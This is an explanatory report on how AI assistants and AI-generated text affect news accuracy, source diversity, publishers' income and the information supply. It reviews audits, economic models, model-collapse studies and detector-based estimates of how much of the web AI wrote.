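The EBU and BBC audit is one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news in different countries. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. A problem was "significant" if it could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading the reader.

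The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The table gives the percentage of each assistant's answers with significant problems. The last column covers only answers that contained quotations.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Context | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 23 | 4 |
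| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 10 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 13 | 20 |

Gemini's poor sourcing accounts for much of the 45% headline figure, which would be about 34% without Gemini. The four assistants were nearly level on accuracy, at 18 to 22%. Copilot had the most accurate quotations but the worst context, so there was no single ranking from best to worst.

Nobody picked the questions to trip up the assistants, but each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have caused some of the stranger links, such as the one to Yle's Wikipedia page. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for an audience and want regulators to act. Nobody rated human-written summaries in the same way, so the audit can't show whether a hurried person would have done better.

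The BBC had run a smaller version of the study six months earlier. Counting only answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The improvement is more impressive because the second round used free versions of the AI assistants, while the first had mostly used paid ones. But the second round also had fewer questions about events that were still unfolding, which may explain some of the drop.

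The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures when the EBU called for new AI rules in July 2026. A Polish research organisation repeated the study in Polish and got similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* ("How artificial intelligence distorts the news", 2026).

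Full Fact's newer test gave more favourable results, although it wasn't a repeat of the earlier one. From mid-July 2026, Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok 22 factual questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known misinformation. Many of the errors involved time-sensitive facts. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, a rate that had changed in June 2025. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

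That is a failure of calibration, and training may contribute to it. In the 2025 audit, the assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU and BBC cite OpenAI researchers who argue that standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Automatic checks can therefore encourage false confidence even without user ratings.

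Search engines may handle false information worse than chatbots do. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse, and people see these without choosing to consult a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever read such summaries.

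Whether a chatbot debunks a known falsehood is easier to score than whether it provides adequate context. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but gave conspiracy theories some legitimacy through poor judgement and missing context. Current chatbots therefore seem fairly reliable on settled facts, but weaker on recent changes and on judging how much confidence a claim deserves.

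### Which sources the companies choose

An answer also depends on which sources the AI company's software can access and which it prioritizes. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) argues that routine product decisions can change the mix of sources without users noticing.

Promptwatch, a company that tracks citations in AI answers, found that Reddit accounted for an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026. On 8 August, ChatGPT changed how it searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. From 14 to 17 August it averaged 0.52%, a drop of 86%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. A similar drop in September 2025, from about 10% to 2%, roughly coincided with a change at Google that stopped automated tools from retrieving 100 search results at once. Another analytics firm doubted that Google's change could explain the whole drop.

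A source can also stay in use after its owners stop maintaining it. Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently hadn't updated an article since 24 April 2026, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. By one estimate, AI systems cited it about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Readers of those answers might not know that Grokipedia was a source or that nobody was correcting its articles.

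Klonick and DiResta's third concern is data that only one company can buy. In August 2026, Google won an auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier, with a $10 million bid, though the sale wasn't final when they wrote. The records include about 100 million emails. Healthy companies don't sell their emails, so a model might learn about business disproportionately from businesses that failed. Klonick and DiResta acknowledge that this is speculative, because nobody knows how much weight Google would give the records.

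The Reddit case is better documented, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse. Reddit has good advice on dishwashers but also many false claims stated confidently, so a drop in citations might have improved accuracy while reducing diversity. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, since a model may use what it learned from Reddit in training without citing it. Still, Klonick and DiResta show that a company can change what hundreds of millions of people read without any of them having reacted to anything. Harm of that kind would fall outside the five premises, which concern selection by people's reactions.

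### Better texts that are more alike

Diversity can also fall when every source is available and every answer is good. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science Advances*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to write stories of about eight sentences. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Independent readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written on average, and the least creative writers improved most. But the stories with AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

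Each writer in that experiment had a good reason to use the tool. Suppose ten people each write a story about the sea. Without help, all ten stories have different plots, but three are dull. If the writers use the tool, none of the stories is dull, but six are about a message in a bottle. Someone who reads only one story is better off with the second set, but someone who reads all ten might prefer the first.

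Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, while GPT-3 had no detectable effect. The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the model's contributions. This suggests that tuning with human feedback narrows what a model writes, perhaps because labellers reward similar answers. But the experiment compared only two models, both long obsolete, and InstructGPT had also learned from example answers, which may have contributed to the effect.

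The loss may be greater for some cultures than for others. When Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues gave 118 people in India and the United States AI writing suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles. Someone describing a festival in Chennai might leave out the details that distinguish it from an American holiday such as Thanksgiving.

These experiments concern stories and essays, where variety is valuable. For the date of an election, ten identical correct answers are ideal. News falls in between, because readers benefit from agreement on how many schools the council tested and from different views on what it should do next. Random variation in a chatbot's answers can introduce errors without offering another point of view. Full Fact found that several models gave different years on different days for England's last major football trophy. Small experiments can't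 settle whether writing across the whole web has become more alike.

### Why fewer visits could mean less news

In the example so far, the Christchurch newspaper's supply of facts has been fixed. But the newspaper pays for its reporting with income from readers, and a parent who gets the answer from a chatbot doesn't see its adverts. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model what might happen next.

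In their model, producers earn money when people visit them, and they can publish truth or lies. Informed consumers recognise lies and ignore them, while uninformed ones can't tell the difference. Lies cost less to produce. AI can affect this system through four channels:

- efficiency, or how easily people can find and use existing information
- the business model, through the share of search time, *λ*, that people spend with AI systems or platforms instead of visiting producers
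- the cost of a lie relative to the truth, *θ*, which lies between 0 and 1
- the share of consumers who can detect lies, *ω*

Suppose at first that nobody lies. In the simplest version of the formula, producers publish this much new information in each period:

- new information = (1 − *λ*) × *v* ÷ *c*

Here *v* is the value of new information to readers and *c* is the cost of producing it. Old information gradually becomes irrelevant, so the total stock shrinks unless producers add to it. The ratio *v*/*c* depends on the size of the stock. When people know very little, each discovery makes the next one easier and more valuable, but once they know a great deal, the stories that remain are harder to produce.

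With the example values Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use to draw their graphs, raising *λ* from 20% to 40% eventually lowers the stock of information by about 19%. If *λ* passes 50%, there isn't enough income to replace outdated information, and the stock falls to zero, which they call information collapse. The values aren't estimates of the real economy, so the 50% threshold isn't a forecast, but the example shows how a gradual loss of visits could have a sudden effect. A temporary shock can also do permanent damage if it pushes the stock below the level from which it can recover.

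Efficiency works differently, because it can help readers at first and harm them later. Suppose there are 100 units of information and a typical person can use half of them. AI raises the share to 70%, so the person goes from 50 units to 70. If producers then cut back until only 60 units remain, the person has 42. But the outcome could also be good, since AI lowers the cost of reporting, for instance by transcribing interviews. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

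The other two channels matter once producers can lie. If informed and uninformed people value new information equally, producers publish only the truth when *ω* + *θ* is greater than 1. Say 60% of consumers can detect lies and a lie costs half as much as the truth. The sum is 1.1, and nobody lies. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 35% of the cost of the truth, the sum falls to 0.95, and with the same example values about 35% of new information is false. But if AI also helps people check claims, so that 70% can detect lies, the sum rises to 1.05 and producers again publish only the truth.

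Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to make lies harder to detect overall, though they call this an open question. Chatbots have successfully debunked foreign propaganda, which is some evidence against this. There is less doubt that AI makes lies easier to produce, as the boy in Ouagadougou showed when he faked news of a coup.

Better chatbots would not solve the problem. As they make fewer errors, people have less reason to visit the original sources, so producers lose income even though the answers improve.

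The model leaves out several things that might prevent this, including subscriptions and producers' ability to build a reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment by Campante and colleagues in which concern about AI misinformation lowered trust in news generally but increased demand for the most trusted outlets. The model best fits free news sites funded by advertising. It fits public broadcasters such as the BBC less well because they don't depend mainly on adverts.

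### What has happened to visits

Good evidence shows that people click less often when a search page has an AI answer. Pew followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1%. However, Google tends to add summaries to questions, and someone who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol might not have clicked anyway. The gap is therefore partly due to differences in what people searched for.

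Survey results are less consistent. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines (reported in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*). But both percentages are of all respondents, and only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so much of the gap may reflect low chatbot use. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

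Publishers report large losses of traffic from search. The *Financial Times* has described a 25 to 30% fall in readers arriving that way. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites, recorded a fall of about a third in visits from Google worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. AI summaries spread quickly in that period, but the comparison starts in the month of an American presidential election, when news searches are unusually high. Google also changes its rankings for other reasons, and young people get more of their news from video. No published figure convincingly separates the effect of AI summaries from these other causes.

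Wikipedia's visits seemed to rise in spring 2025, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, then found that many of the extra visitors were bots built to look human. After it corrected the figures, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation blamed AI answers and social media, but comparing two years of traffic can't show how much of the loss each caused. Lyu and colleagues got better evidence of AI's effect by comparing Wikipedia articles that resembled what ChatGPT could write with articles that didn't. Among newly created, popular articles, those that ChatGPT could imitate lost more views and edits after its launch.

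The strongest evidence that AI reduces the supply of public information comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was of little use. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners, and the average quality of posts didn't change, so the loss wasn't confined to poor or repeated questions.

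A programmer who asks ChatGPT may well get a faster answer, but the answer stays private, so the next programmer with the same problem can't find it. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found no drop in activity in Reddit's programming communities, which they attributed to the social ties there. It is harder for a chatbot to replace a community that people visit partly for company.

There is therefore evidence that AI can harm sources by undermining their business models, but it remains unproven that fewer visits to news sites lead to less reporting. Newspapers were closing and cutting staff long before chatbots existed, and nobody has yet worked out how many reporters have lost their jobs because of AI summaries.

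### When models learn from their own output

If people publish less and models generate more of what is published, future models may increasingly learn from the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that this can lead to model collapse, in which rare material disappears first and the output then becomes repetitive or wrong. They repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own output, and by the ninth round its response to a prompt about medieval church architecture was a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

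A smaller example shows why. Imagine 100 articles about lead in water, one of which mentions that old taps can spoil a test. A model learns that 1% of articles mention taps and writes 100 new ones, each with a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from those 100 articles, it can't recover the missing point. After five rounds, the chance that the point has disappeared is about 73%, even without any bias against mentioning it.

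In that example, each new set of articles replaces the last. Developers can instead keep the originals and add each new batch to them, so that the article about taps is always there. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that errors kept growing when synthetic data replaced real data, but stayed within a limit when the two accumulated. The article's share of the data can still shrink, though. If none of the first 100 new articles mentioned taps, that share would drop from 1% to 0.5%.

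Recent work suggests that the outcome also depends on the kind of synthetic text. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures of text. When one-third of the mixture was web pages rephrased by a model and the rest was ordinary web text, training was five to ten times faster at large scale, with no sign of collapse. Mixtures containing textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did show some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. This fits the distinction between a summary and a fabrication, since a rephrased page still contains facts from the original.

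The replacement case therefore looks unrealistic for large developers, who keep old data and filter new data. It could matter more for a small developer who trains on whatever is online, depending on how much of that a model wrote. Model collapse is a weaker argument for protecting journalism than it first appears, but the usual reply, that developers can keep old data, doesn't account for new facts. An archive of human writing from 2022 can keep a model fluent and varied, but the parent in Christchurch can't learn from it what the council found on 12 March.

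### Paying the sources

The most direct remedy is for AI companies to pay for the content they use, as some already do. Reddit has licensing deals with OpenAI and Google, reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet don't include licence fees in their model, but the fees are easy to add. When *λ* rises from 20% to 40%, producers keep 60% of the possible visits instead of 80%. If AI companies paid half of what the diverted visits would have earned, producers would recover the income from another 20% of the possible visits, which would bring their income back to its earlier level. The payment has to depend on what producers publish, though. A fixed fee for an archive helps a newspaper survive, but it doesn't make the next investigation more profitable, except by improving the newspaper's position when the deal comes up for renewal.

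AI companies may be moving towards paying for new material. Gorchinskaya, in *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, quotes Nick Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who says that AI companies no longer need to pay for training data but will pay for current news. Thompson may be optimistic because his company sells current news. Gorchinskaya also notes that deals became rarer in 2025 and went mainly to the largest publishers. A paper in Christchurch might have no deal, even if it were the only source for the story about school water.

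Paying publishers according to how often AI systems use their work also rewards a proxy for the work's value. In August 2025, Perplexity announced a scheme that would share 80% of the revenue from a $5 monthly subscription among publishers, based partly on how often its answers cited them. A newspaper paid by the citation has a reason to publish what chatbots cite, such as short pages that answer common questions, whether or not they contain new reporting. Companies already tailor their pages to chatbots without being paid for citations, because a mention is useful advertising.

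Attribution costs less than payment, and a clear link lets the parent check the date and find the second report. But the link doesn't help the newspaper much if hardly anyone follows it, and a wrong link can do harm. In BBC research that accompanied the 2025 audit, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A licence doesn't guarantee attribution either. Reddit's citations in ChatGPT fell sharply despite its deal with OpenAI.

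Publishers that aren't paid can block AI companies from collecting their articles. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU audit normally do this but lifted their blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get worse answers than the audit recorded. Blocking strengthens a publisher's bargaining position, but it leaves chatbots with the sites that are still open, including propaganda sites whose operators want chatbots to copy them. Gorchinskaya cites an estimate that one Russian-linked network produces 3 million fake articles a year, although nobody knows how many people read them.

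Courts may settle part of this. In September 2025, Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI summaries that it says cost it millions of dollars. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that copyright exceptions such as fair use, which allows some copying without permission in the US, were not designed with these effects in mind. A ruling for publishers would give them a right they could sell, but small publishers would probably still need to bargain together.

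ChatEurope is an example of a chatbot that publishers control. It answers only from articles supplied by its media partners, in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and always links to its sources. According to ChatEurope, this works when the articles contain the answer, but many users wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles can't give. The chatbot received about 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026, or roughly 5,600 a month, and the first month was the busiest.

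## How much content is AI-generated, and how much of it people see

The fourth premise is that AI output reaches many people or displaces better material. The evidence from Stack Overflow and search pages is about displacement. Reach is harder to establish, because counting web pages is much easier than counting how often people read them.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The main measurements for 2026 are well below that estimate, ranging from 10% to 50%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the studies counted.

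### Why the figures differ

Suppose a hair salon's website has ten pages, eight from 2019 and two added this year. A chatbot wrote one of the new pages from a one-line request. The owner wrote the other and had a chatbot tidy the grammar. AI wrote 10% of the site's pages and wrote or edited 20%. Of this year's pages, it wrote 50% and wrote or edited 100%. A headline about the site could use any of these four figures.

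AI text is also more common on English pages than on pages in other languages. Pages rarely have labels showing whether a person or an AI wrote them, so researchers rely on detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Some studies publish the share of pages that the detector flagged, and others correct that share for the detector's mistakes.

Most of these studies draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives a large sample of public web pages about once a month. The archive leaves out pages behind logins, material inside apps, and sites that block its software, so it covers very little of Facebook or TikTok.

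### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector gives each text a score, and researchers flag the text if the score passes a chosen threshold. Pangram, from a company of the same name, was trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, a free detector, measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Both miss some AI text and flag some human text. Sensitivity is the share of AI text that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human text that it does not flag.

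Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1,000 out of 10,000 pages, or 10%. The usual correction is:

- true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

That gives 0.09 ÷ 0.59, or about 15%. As a check, if AI wrote 1,525 of the pages, the detector would correctly flag 915 of them and wrongly flag about 85 of the other 8,475, for a total of about 1,000. If the specificity were only 0.95, the true share would be about 9%, so a correction can raise or lower the figure.

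False positives from AI detectors matter most when AI text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly AI-generated and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if the detector caught every AI site, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be human-written.

The arithmetic is easy but requires error rates for real web pages. Pages archived before ChatGPT give a decent estimate of specificity, because nearly every one flagged as AI-generated must be a mistake. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires text known to come from AI. Researchers use test collections for this, but the AI text in them may be easier or harder to recognise than AI text on ordinary web pages.

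### The largest count

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains, using 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page containing English. A statistical model estimated the share of AI text and the detectors' error rates together, using the 30 snapshots from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors flagged human writing as AI. The model allowed this false-positive rate to vary with a page's language, length, type of web address and position in the network of links.

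In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The category "edited" is broad here. Visokay and colleagues also tested the detectors on essays for which they knew how much AI had written. The Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of the essays in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text. The 23.6% must therefore include pages that people mostly wrote themselves.

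The share varied widely between different parts of the web:

| Pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| On the most central domains | 11.6% |
| On the least central domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

Centrality here means PageRank, a score that is higher when many well-linked sites link to a domain. The top group has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two lowest groups include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. AI text has grown in every group, but faster in the lowest two, which hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021.

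The narrow interval around 23.6% understates the uncertainty. When Visokay and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the detectors' accuracy changed once after 2021, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no change in accuracy, it was 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let specificity drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. A rise in flags can mean that there is more AI text, or that the detector has started to mistake more human text for AI text, perhaps because people have picked up chatbots' phrases. The researchers couldn't tell from the data which was happening, so they had to make an assumption about how the detectors' accuracy changed.

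Binoculars, the second detector, did little better than chance on real web pages. Among pages that both detectors had scored in recent snapshots, it flagged only 8 to 13% of those that Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends mainly on Pangram, whose maker gave the team research credits but, according to the paper, had no say in the research. The figure for pages without English is the least reliable, because the open version of Pangram detected only 36% of the AI text in the non-English test collection.

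### How Pew got 10%

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study published in August 2026. They ran the same open version of Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. It flagged 10% of the pages from the July 2026 snapshot. Pew's use of only English pages can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is 32.8%, which is higher than their overall estimate.

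This is partly because Pew reported the raw share. With the error rates in the earlier example, a raw share of 10% would mean a true share of about 15%.

The two studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of the pages Common Crawl captured over the whole period. Pew describes no such minimum, so its sample probably includes login screens and other pages with almost no text. If 15% of all pages contained AI text and all of those pages met the 500-character minimum, then 26% of the pages that met it would contain AI text. That is much closer to 32.8%, though assuming that every AI page met the minimum is deliberately generous.

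The studies also used the detector differently. Pew chose a threshold that made the open version of Pangram match the company's commercial one. Visokay and colleagues chose theirs using test collections, and they extracted each page's main text before scoring it. On pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% in Pew's samples but 4.5% of the English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' data.

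Some of the difference is still unexplained. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of English pages if they dropped the length requirement and the text extraction. They say this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range. Pew's figure probably underestimates how many substantial English pages contain AI text, while the higher figure depends on more assumptions.

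Pew also flagged 35% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot that were published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A study of the Internet Archive also found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. However, Pew notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. News sites and blogs have more reason to include one than a hair salon's site does, so the dated pages may not be typical of new pages.

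Changes in wording offer a rough check that doesn't depend on a detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. The combined use of a set of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000, mostly by early 2024. People can copy these habits too, so the counts support the upward trend but don't show how many pages AI wrote.

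### New articles and whole websites

The highest recent figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines. Its study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averaged the results of three commercial detectors, including Pangram, on 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026. A year after ChatGPT's release, AI had written most of the text in 36% of new articles. That share reached 49.6% in early 2025 and was almost unchanged a year later, at 49.9%.

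The sample is narrow because it includes only articles with a publication date and code that marks the page as an article for search engines. Businesses that want to appear in search results have a particular reason to add that code and to produce articles cheaply. Detector errors matter less here than in the other studies, because a false-positive rate under 2% hardly changes a figure near 50%. But Graphite measured how often the detectors missed AI text by using articles generated from a simple prompt. Chatbot drafts rewritten by a person may be harder to detect, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are now partly human and partly AI.

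The total share of AI text could still be growing despite Graphite's plateau. Suppose that every year a fifth of the web is replaced and half of the new pages are AI-written. Starting from zero, the total share would be 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three. But the yearly increase would shrink from 10 points to 8 and then about 6, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the increase got larger. Perhaps product descriptions and business pages, which Graphite excludes, are catching up with articles. Web pages may also be getting replaced faster, or one of the measurements may be wrong.

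He and Govindan counted whole websites instead. For each site, they scored 15 pages with Binoculars and used the spread of scores to judge whether AI had written most of the site. Pooling pages reduces the effect of the detector's mistakes. The method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of sites archived in 2014, including one that hosted the Bible. That text appears so often in language models' training data that it looks as predictable as AI-generated text.

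Among 117,000 sites with enough English prose, the share dominated by AI text rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. He and Govindan call this a lower bound, because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models. Their method detected nearly all the AI-written sites in their tests, but they had made those sites themselves, by replacing the text of old pages or using commercial website builders. Binoculars did badly on ordinary pages in the larger study, so the method should also be tested on real sites whose authorship is known.

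### American newspapers

News is a better test of the argument than salon websites because people use it to form beliefs about public events. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and about 4% as partly AI-generated, 9.1% in total.

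False positives can't account for much of this. Pangram flagged about 17,000 articles, and at the 0.08% false positive rate found in an outside evaluation, a sample this size would produce about 150 false positives. The study has a conflict of interest, since two of its authors had introduced Pangram in an earlier paper. GPTZero, a rival detector, classified 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles the same way.

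Much of the AI text was in routine coverage. Among topics, detected AI use was highest for weather, at 27.7%, compared with 4.3% for conflict and war. It was 31.0% in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8.0% in English. The detector became less likely to flag 300 English articles after the researchers machine-translated them, which suggests that translation wasn't causing false alarms in Spanish.

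Pangram also flagged AI text in 4.5% of recent opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by guest contributors, including senators and chief executives.

### From pages to readers

These counts measure prevalence, but the fourth premise depends more on exposure, or what people actually see.

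In a hypothetical web of 1,000 pages, AI wrote 240. Ten pages are popular and get 10,000 views a month each, while the other 990 get ten each. If humans wrote all ten popular pages, AI text gets 2,400 of the 109,900 monthly views, or about 2%. If AI wrote one of the ten, its share of views is 11%, and if it wrote five, 48%. The prevalence of AI text is 24% in every case, but its share of views depends mostly on who wrote the ten popular pages.

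PageRank predicts how often someone who followed links at random would land on each site. It gives only a rough estimate of exposure, because hardly anyone uses the web this way. People type questions into Google, open apps and return to sites they already know. Over the years Visokay and colleagues studied, the most central domains had 4.2% of the pages but would have received 30.2% of the visits from someone following links at random. Together with the August 2026 estimates, these visit shares suggest that 16 to 21% of such visits would be to pages with AI text, a little less than the 24% of pages that contain it.

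Search rankings better reflect what people see. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, by the agency Graphite, covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 searches, collected in June 2025. A detector classified 14% of the articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of those ranked first. Graphite estimates that the detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles. Correcting for this with the earlier formula lowers the figures to roughly 10% and 3%. Since people tend to click on the top results, their exposure to AI-generated articles through search in mid-2025 was probably lower than the overall figure suggests.

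Graphite concludes that AI-generated articles perform badly in search, and it suspects that this is why their share of new articles stopped growing. But AI articles could rank lower because they are new, since search results include articles from before ChatGPT that have had years to collect links. Graphite also makes money by helping companies rank well, so it has an interest in showing that cheap automated articles don't work. The data are more than a year old, and newer models may write articles that rank better.

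Search results for practical questions already contained a fair amount of AI text in 2025. In a study by He and Govindan that used 10,000 Bing searches based on the titles of wikiHow articles, AI text dominated 13.6% of the linked sites that could be classified. For about two-thirds of the searches, at least one of the top 20 results led to such a site. If each result independently had only a 5.3% chance of leading to one, that would be enough to produce the two-thirds figure, and a person who opened a single result would usually avoid these sites.

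AI text also appears to be less common in newspapers with more readers. Russell and colleagues flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019 and cover print, so they are only a guide to online readership, but the typical reader of a large national paper probably sees much less AI text than the overall rate of 9.1% suggests. People in a town with one small newspaper may see more, and they have fewer other sources for checking local stories.

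These counts don't include text that an AI system writes for one person on the spot. Bestvater and colleagues report that about half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. People also see AI summaries above Google's search results, even when none of the articles below are AI-generated. For someone who asks a chatbot several questions a day, the answers may well be the main source of AI text, and a survey of web pages would not include them. Exposure to AI output in general is therefore higher than the search data suggest, but those data are more relevant if the premise concerns AI-generated articles that compete with human ones.

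### Video and feeds

Video matters more than text in feeds, and text detectors can't measure how much of it is AI-generated. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, has counted AI-generated videos among those shown to new accounts. This is closer to measuring what people see than a count of uploads, but it is a vendor's estimate. New accounts also have no viewing history, so their feeds may be quite different from those of established users.

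Views are also extremely concentrated in a few videos, which makes small samples unreliable. The fake coup video from Ouagadougou had more than 12 million views. If 10,000 other AI clips had 100 views each, they would total a million, and a sample that missed the coup video would miss over 90% of the views. It would be better to sample views at random instead of videos, so that a clip's chance of being picked is proportional to its views. A platform could do this from its own logs. Outside researchers could approximate it by asking a representative group of users to share what appears in their feeds, much as Milli and colleagues did for Twitter. Someone would then have to judge whether each video was AI-generated, and those judgements would need the same correction for errors as the text detectors' results.

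A view can also last anywhere from a second to an hour. If someone scrolls past twenty AI clips and then watches a 40-minute documentary, AI content makes up most of the items they saw but almost none of their viewing time.

### Quality and motive

A detector's flag doesn't show whether a page is accurate. Both a paragraph that a salon owner tidied with AI and an invented medical study can count as AI text, while a lie written by a person counts as human text. A forecast that software fills in from official weather data may be reliable.

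Russell and colleagues examined accuracy separately. They report that 41% of articles labelled as AI-generated contained hallucinations, and that these articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain them as articles labelled human-written. Small papers use more AI and probably have fewer editors, so part of that difference may come from the newsroom rather than the software. Of 200 flagged articles the researchers read, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

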